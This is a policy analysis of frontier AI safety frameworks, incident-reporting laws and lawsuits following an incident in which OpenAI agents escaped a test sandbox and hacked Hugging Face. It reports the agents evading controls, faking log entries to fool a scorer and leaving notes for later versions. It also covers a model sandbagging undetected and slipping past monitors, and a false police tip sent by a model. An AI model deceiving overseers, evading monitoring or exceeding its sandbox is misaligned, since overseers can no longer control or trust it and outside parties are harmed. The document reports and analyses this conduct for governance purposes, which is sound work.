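The third dispute concerns a danger that OpenAI's main framework doesn't rate. The Frontier Governance Framework lists four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer's controls. OpenAI set out tiers from 1 to 3 for each risk except manipulation. On September 14, 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had published no tier for any of its major releases since May, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

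OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit the law. Forlini (2026) reported both the allegation and the reply in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The reply closely followed what OpenAI (2026) had written when it announced the newer framework in May. It answers the part of the complaint about cyberattacks, because OpenAI had rated the new models for them under the Preparedness Framework, where Critical has the same definition as the newer framework's top cyber tier, but it doesn't answer the part about loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't rate.

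OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory and could change substantially. It may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. But OpenAI stated in the same document that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, so it can't easily argue that rating severity is impossible.

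OpenAI had published a good deal of relevant evidence. The day it released Astra, it disclosed that the model was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope but harder to monitor. When researchers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and when they asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. Under the newer framework, a model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it matches a human expert on complex, sustained work and can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests.

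Astra's results seem to fall close to that line. "Sometimes" is less than "reliably", but a model that reliably hides poor performance already meets part of the description. If OpenAI had published a tier, it would have had to say which side of the line Astra was on and why. Instead, it gave readers a list of honest and rather worrying findings with no overall grade, which is much the same problem readers have with incident reports.

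### When a safety decision cost the company something

The frameworks do sometimes constrain the labs. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the first time it had used that level. The level's safeguards were aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and at theft of the model. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was capable enough to require them, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied them as a precaution. The constraint was modest, since Anthropic still released the model and the new restrictions on users covered a narrow range of topics. But the company applied a stricter level than its evidence showed was necessary, which is the opposite of what critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex.

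OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating and was pausing internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A larger interruption had begun earlier, after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of whatever it monitors. It also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", which are real sacrifices for a company competing with other labs.

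OpenAI paused for two weeks in response to an incident, though, and no threshold in the Preparedness Framework required it to. The most expensive safety decision of the summer was therefore largely at the company's discretion. OpenAI seems to have recognized the gap, since it wrote in the same post that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

The formal process for Astra was quick by comparison. On September 1, OpenAI declared the model Critical and announced in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on August 18 it was still describing the update as future work. OpenAI was therefore drawing up the detailed standard for a Critical model while developing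 one that was probably Critical. This doesn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate, and OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening them.

On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI based the decision on the model's behavior rather than its abilities, and made it before any public incident forced it to. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which limited the commercial damage.

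Decisions that set a company back can also serve its interests. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring and stronger security during model development, though it had lobbied against the state's AI law the year before. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, says such rules could become a "moat" protecting large companies from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply, but that they might still be necessary. His objection applies better to the lobbying than to the pause, because pausing alone gives OpenAI's rivals time to catch up.

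### Weaker promises to pause

Companies were making weaker promises about when they would stop, even as they showed that they could. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, published its latest AI Safety Index. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

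Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The institute has long wanted drastic action on AI, and several reviewers share its concerns, so the grades partly reflect the reviewers' views of what a company ought to do. The finding about pauses depends less on opinion, because anyone can check it by comparing an old policy with a new one.

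The companies' main explanation is competition. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped a promise not to train more powerful models until adequate safeguards were ready. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Google DeepMind presented the safeguards in the 2025 version of its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's precautions do little good if others take none.

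OpenAI's version is more limited. Its Preparedness Framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge that it is doing so, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI again decides whether it has met them.

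The competitive argument is consistent with the general warnings, and it leads to Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, in which no company would have to stop alone. The argument is weakest for the leading developer. A company that reaches a dangerous ability first can't say that a rival has already released it, and a pause does the most good at that point. OpenAI and Anthropic are often in the lead. Without a firm commitment from them, the public can't know whether they will stop until they face the decision.

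## When does the law require an incident to be reported?

US law rarely requires a developer to report an AI incident unless someone has been hurt. Three states have reporting laws for frontier models, but only California's is in force, and a state official testified in August 2026 that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet that law's reporting threshold. The European Union's rules are broader, but they too depend on the developer to recognize that an incident is reportable.

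### California's four categories

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report every "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, gives four kinds:

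1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

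A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

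These definitions leave large gaps. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was injured. A developer could also lose control of its agents dozens of times without having to report it, provided that nobody got hurt and the agents hadn't deceived it. Three of the four categories require actual harm. Only the deception category covers incidents because of what they reveal about risk, and it comes with several conditions.

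A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the reporting section, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, the report need only include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

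Members of the public can also file reports, through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The statute exempts reports from California's public-records law, so the public can't read them. From 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and governor an anonymized yearly summary, so people might never learn which company reported what.

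### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, Illinois General Assembly) use the same four categories and figures. Neither law is in force yet. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Illinois's takes effect the same day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), although many of its duties begin in 2028.

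| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | Learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
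| First anonymized summary due | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

When the reporting period starts may matter more than how many hours it lasts. In California, a developer could argue that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it finished its review and concluded that the event qualified as one. That argument is weaker in New York and Illinois, where the period starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred, even if it has not yet reached a conclusion.

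In the Hugging Face case, though, OpenAI admitted responsibility the day after it traced the attack to its own agents, sooner than any of the usual deadlines would have required.

### Did the Hugging Face intrusion qualify?

Three of California's four categories clearly don't apply, so only the deception category could. Loss of control and stolen or altered weights both count only if someone is injured. The intrusion was arguably a loss of control, but it injured nobody. The damage was also far below the third category's $1 billion threshold.

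In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a July commentary for the legal site Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category's conditions one at a time and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

The model must first have deceived its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible because the agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents may just have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

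Investigators have since found faked entries in the agents' logs, which strengthens the evidence of deception, as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted in September. The agents were apparently trying to fool the test's automated scorer, so a court would have to decide whether the scorer was part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". There is a reasonable case that it was, because the agents believed it might disqualify their answers.

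The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but it was testing whether models could complete a set hacking task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed the test to produce deception or an attack on a real company, so this requirement is probably met.

In the statute, this exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour. If a developer lost control of a model during a safety test and somebody was injured, the developer would still have to report it. Press accounts have described the exclusion as much broader. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and that it covers only incidents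 that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. Mission Local likewise described all reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly's background paper for the legislature's August 10 hearing, also omits this category. Its summary of SB 53 mentions only incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. A legislator who relied on that summary would have thought the Hugging Face case was simple.

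The last condition is that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to meet, because an incident with little financial damage and no injuries is much less severe than one that kills dozens of people. That is a good argument about scale, but the small damage can't settle whether the condition was met, because the condition concerns what the incident demonstrates about risk. The agents' conduct also matched two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

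A developer's general warnings could bear on whether it must report an incident. OpenAI has called the attack a warning shot, which makes it awkward for the company to argue that the attack demonstrated no increase in catastrophic risk. It could still argue that the attack revealed an existing risk without increasing it. The statute's wording allows either reading.

At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His conclusion is defensible, but he testified 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed findings, including the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is true, but whether this incident met the conditions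 for deception is a separate question. Snow's testimony is the view of the agency that receives the reports, and no court has ruled on the question.

### The false police tip

The tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police is much easier to rule out as a reportable incident. It injured nobody, and it does not fit the deception category because, although it could have misled the police, it was not aimed at Anthropic's controls. As a smaller model, Haiku 4.5 may also fall below the computing threshold, in which case SB 53 would encourage a report but not require one. Even a convincing tip that led detectives to the wrong person would not have been reportable unless somebody had been physically hurt.

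### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to the death of even one person, serious harm to even one person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must track such incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

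The Act gives these companies no deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply, supplies four:

| Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
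| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The five-day tier is the most important difference from California, because a cybersecurity breach can qualify without any injury. The Hugging Face intrusion fits that tier better than it fits anything in SB 53. However, the breach has to be "serious". The Act's own definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that had not signed the Code could argue that it owed no report. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, and Meta has refused. The rules also apply less clearly to a research prototype that OpenAI never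 intended to sell.

The reporting duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce it, including with fines, only on August 2, 2026. The attack on Hugging Face happened after the duty took effect but a few weeks before the Commission could enforce it. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

European officials might now learn about an incident at a Californian company that California's officials never hear about. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission and member states share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, and they urge the United States to use this provision.

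### Why "not reportable" does not mean minor

An official finding that an incident was not reportable means only that the facts did not match a definition, and the incident may still have been serious. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage," he replied. A developer can truthfully state that the law did not require it to report an incident, but this does not mean that officials considered the incident minor.

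The high threshold also makes the developer the main judge of severity, because the developer decides first whether an incident qualifies. If it decides that one doesn't, the state may have no report to compare with the company's public account. KQED contrasts this with California's data breach rules, which require a hacked company to disclose the breach. No equivalent rule requires a company to make a public statement when its model did the hacking.

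According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru of Anthropic told legislators at the August hearing that Claude had broken into real organizations' systems while believing it was still in an exercise, and that "no customer data was affected". Thirty days later, Anthropic withdrew the claim about Claude's beliefs and disclosed that one model had reached users' data. Guru may have been referring to Anthropic's own customers, and her account of Claude's beliefs was the company's position at the time. But the legislators were hearing Anthropic's judgment of its own incidents, and SB 53 had given them nothing to check it against.

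SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. This could in principle apply to a general warning as well as a severity judgment. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest initial severity judgment that later proves too mild would probably be exempt, and those are the judgments readers most need help with. New York's version has the same exemption, and its penalties for large developers are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

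Large developers must also send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state could learn of a problem from these summaries before anyone gets hurt, but they are confidential and the developer writes them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

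### Proposals to lower the threshold

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it began supporting only after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's definition of such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

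Because of the word "could", this definition includes near misses, and it would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI attached the definition to a duty to monitor, and its request, as The Next Web describes it, did not lower the threshold for reporting. A developer might therefore have to monitor for such an incident but have no duty to tell the state after finding one. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

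Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much an incident is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Labs would have to report theft of a model or loss of control even if nobody was harmed. This proposal nearly makes signal value the legal test. They also want agencies to have the power to refine the rules and investigate, because a date and a short summary would not have been enough to establish the main facts about the Hugging Face incident, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before.

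In November the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a longer study of how to implement SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026). It calls the law a "critical first step" and argues that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists how officials should sort incident reports among the early choices that will shape the system for years. Some of its contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in that choice, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

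California's legislature can change the threshold at any time, but SB 53's annual review may not prompt it to. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Each year the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Critical safety incident", the definition that decided the Hugging Face case, is not on the list. New York and Illinois require broader reviews, in which officials can recommend any change to the law. For a national law, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) recommends going further by letting agencies set and enforce formal standards.

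One objection to stricter rules is their cost. In 2025 OpenAI warned Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot", as Quiroz-Gutierrez recalled when the company changed its position. SB 53 requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, but its incident rule applies to frontier developers of any size. Even so, few small companies can afford to train a model above the computing threshold, and a short report costs little. Constant monitoring, which OpenAI asked for, and detailed investigation are the expensive parts. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

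The other objection is that a lower threshold would give officials too many trivial reports and discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena propose ways to limit both effects. Developers could report most incidents periodically, in anonymized batches, and send brief notices of urgent ones while still containing them. The law could also set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by assessing less.

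Experience in the nuclear industry suggests that officials can cope with many minor reports if they have the staff to sort them. The US nuclear regulator screens out most event reports at the first stage and analyses the rest. More reports would be of little use to California's emergency office without people who can screen AI reports in the same way.

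## How have officials responded to the labs' accounts?

The attorneys general of 16 US states have challenged OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies on the public's behalf. Most of their allegations concern how OpenAI ran its tests, but some concern whether OpenAI told the truth. They have not yet proved any of these allegations in court.

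### The letter from 15 attorneys general

On August 3, 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, 15 attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led the group (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), whose members were all Republicans, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They wrote that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, but did not accuse it of violating a specific statute.

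They also asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them in a controlled way. Stopping the tests would make it harder for OpenAI to find out whether a model is dangerous. A month after the request, OpenAI relied on such tests when it rated Astra as Critical.

The attorneys general quoted OpenAI's own post about the incident several times, but only to describe the test and to identify the records they wanted. They quoted none of the company's general warnings or safety promises. To show that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks", they relied on press reports that an agent had left notes for later versions of itself, that monitoring systems had been off during some earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of test data.

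OpenAI's warnings would have been more useful to officials than the press reports. In December 2025 the company said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels of cybersecurity capability", according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' score on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. A company that prepares for every new model to be highly capable at hacking can't easily argue that it had no reason to secure its hacking tests. The press reports did have the advantage of covering failures of control as well as growing skill.

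The letter also repeated errors from the first accounts of the attack. The attorneys general described a single agent trying to steal an answer key, but the August reports put the number of agents at about 700 and corrected the motive. Officials who rely on a company's early account can repeat its mistakes even when they are angry with the company.

Bird went further in public than in the letter. In Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), a press release from the same day, she said that OpenAI had "downplayed the severity of this breach" and been "vague in its public response", and that this had led to public distrust. The first charge is hard to reconcile with OpenAI calling the incident unprecedented and Altman calling it significant. The second charge was fair, because OpenAI had not yet said how many agents took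 part or that its staff had seen warning signs in May and June.

### Alabama's subpoena

On August 24 one of the letter's signatories, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer-protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). His announcement doesn't quote any statement by OpenAI, whether a warning or a promise. The subpoena opens an inquiry and doesn't establish that OpenAI did anything wrong.

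Consumer law fits this case awkwardly because the main victim was another technology company, not an Alabama consumer. Marshall will probably need to connect the attack to something OpenAI told or sold to Alabamians, most obviously its promises about safety.

Marshall called the attack an "AI lab leak" and said it showed that people's worst fears about AI "are not just theoretical". He treated an event that injured nobody as evidence of worse to come, much as Amodei did in his September essay. He and the labs agree at least that the danger is serious.

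### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack, according to Huo's NPR report, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He already had some leverage over the company because in 2025 he was one of the officials who cleared its corporate restructuring, under a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The newsletter Shopifreaks relayed those terms from Politico in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

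Bonta sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. He relied on two laws that are older and much broader than California's new AI law, which officials had said did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove that a statement was fraudulent under this law, the state only has to show that it was likely to deceive the public, not that anyone intended it to. The second, public nuisance law, covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights or safety, such as polluting a river, whether or not anyone made a misleading statement.

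OpenAI has already admitted the attack, the reduced safeguards and the earlier warning signs, so California Attorney General Bonta's allegations are mostly about what the company knew and why it went ahead. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, that it broke its internal policies, and that a culture of putting growth before safety made the attack predictable. He makes these allegations on "information and belief", the usual legal wording for claims that a party believes but has not yet proved.

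Bonta's account differs from OpenAI's in at least one detail. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI wrote in its August report that its investigators made the connection themselves on July 20 and then contacted Hugging Face. The difference may matter less than it seems, since Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier.

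Unlike the 15 attorneys general, Bonta makes OpenAI's public statements part of his case. In his introduction he writes that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade" while repeatedly assuring people that it had appropriate safeguards, including robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. He uses the warnings to argue that OpenAI understood the danger, and the assurances to argue that it misled people about its precautions. The introduction paraphrases both, and the only warning it quotes directly is from current and former employees, who wrote of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term.

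The complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from what OpenAI told Bonta's office. Bonta alleges that the company otherwise answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. At the announcement, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Without details of the incidents, the public can't tell how many resembled that attack. Bonta's phrase could suggest 80 attacks on other companies, but the count could include much smaller incidents, such as a loss of control during a test.

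### What California wants, and OpenAI's answer

Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he objects to. He also wants the court to restore money that people and organizations lost because of those practices, impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, and order abatement, which means ending a nuisance.

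The penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading assurance once for each of a million Californians who saw it, the total would be $2.5 billion. The orders could matter more than either figure, because a judge could end up supervising how OpenAI tests its models.

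OpenAI answered in a statement to CNBC, which Smalley quotes. It said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour, and listed its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organizations, and its stronger safeguards. It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major lab has identified.

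The statement deals mainly with what OpenAI did after the attack, whereas the alleged deception concerns its earlier promises. It also doesn't explain the 80 cases. OpenAI has a reasonable objection to being singled out, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. But the argument could hurt OpenAI in court, because if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI can less easily claim that it was unforeseeable.

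### What a warning can do in court

A plaintiff who accuses a company of carelessness usually has to show that it could have foreseen the harm, which is much easier if the company predicted the harm in public. Four nonprofit groups based a private lawsuit on this idea. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (November 12, 2026), they ask a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They summarize the companies' warnings of catastrophe and write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They also quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", among other statements.

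Foresight has to match the harm that occurred. A forecast of human extinction from 2015 doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI expected its sandbox to fail in 2026. The December 2025 warning about hacking is a much closer match, and the internal alerts that OpenAI's staff saw in June are closer still.

OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" in July, which made it sound grave. In court, the same word could also suggest that nobody could have expected the attack, which Bonta calls "entirely foreseeable". Both descriptions can be true, because an event can be the first of its kind even if people have predicted it for years.

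A warning can also protect a company by counting as disclosure, an issue raised by Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, over what ChatGPT had allegedly done to its users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten counts, with claims including deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and a request for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The attorney general's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, alleges that OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings.

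In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General Uthmeier quotes OpenAI's promises to contradict them. He begins with the company's page on parental controls, to which he replies, "Not so." Later he quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and cites its assurances that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. He counters these with research on harmful chatbot advice and cases in which users died or killed others after ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged or helped them. He also objects that advertisements for ChatGPT didn't mention that it makes mistakes.

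I doubt it would help OpenAI much to argue that its chief executive's decade of warnings about AI shows the company hasn't concealed the danger, because a disclosure has to be about the risk in question. A parent who has read that AI might end civilization has learned nothing about whether a chatbot will discuss suicide with a 16-year-old. ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes is more relevant, but it doesn't cover that risk either.

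Disclosing risks is even less useful as a defence against third parties. Someone who signs up for ChatGPT after reading a warning has arguably accepted some risk, but Hugging Face accepted none when OpenAI tested a model on its own computers. That may be one reason California added a nuisance claim, which OpenAI's general warnings about AI wouldn't defeat.

California's argument about deception depends on a third effect of warnings, which is to make a company's reassurances more persuasive. If a company just says its product is safe, many people will discount this as sales talk. They have more reason to believe its description of its precautions if it first explains that its models could be dangerous. This also makes the description more misleading if the precautions weren't there. But the warning isn't evidence that the reassurance was false. Bonta needs evidence of how OpenAI ran its tests,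 and he says the company is withholding much of it.

Some of these theories are more established than others. Courts have handled deceptive advertising for generations. Nuisance claims against manufacturers have had mixed results. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it knowing it was hazardous, but in 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend nuisance law to opioid marketing. The least tested theory is that forecasts of a catastrophe can prove that a company foresaw a much smaller accident.

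If courts accept that idea, lawyers may advise developers to say less about danger. But saying nothing invites an accusation of concealment like Florida's. A company would be safest issuing a warning broad enough to count as disclosure but too vague to prove that the company knew about any particular fault, and such a warning would be of little use to the public.

### What Anthropic tells investors

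Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must list the risks to investors. Anthropic's list, in the registration statement (S-1) it filed on October 26, 2026, is unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the section has about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's.

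In its S-1 filing, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase Nolan (2026) highlights in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warns that as AI systems gain autonomy they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". In an amended version on November 10, Anthropic added that the harm from a catastrophic incident might be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. The four nonprofits cite this version in their lawsuit.

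Even so, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing plays down the danger. He writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business problems, because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. His complaint is compatible with the page counts, since lawyers tend to include every risk. Shareholders can sue over an omission, while an extra paragraph costs almost nothing. Investors can therefore learn little from the length of the list about which dangers worry the company most.

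A company takes a legal risk when it tells investors that something "could" happen after it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook over risk factors that described the misuse of users' data as a possibility. The shareholders alleged that the company knew the misuse had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it without a decision. When Anthropic warned investors about AI acting harmfully on its own, its models had already broken into other organizations' systems four times. Anthropic had published accounts of all four incidents, which makes its position much stronger than Facebook's as the shareholders described it.

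Severity judgments will also matter more to investors once a developer's shares trade on a stock market, because a report that calls an incident minor can affect the share price. If the incident turns out to be serious, shareholders may ask what the company knew when it called it minor. This gives developers a reason to grade incidents carefully, and perhaps a reason not to grade them at all.

### The White House and the cryptography announcement

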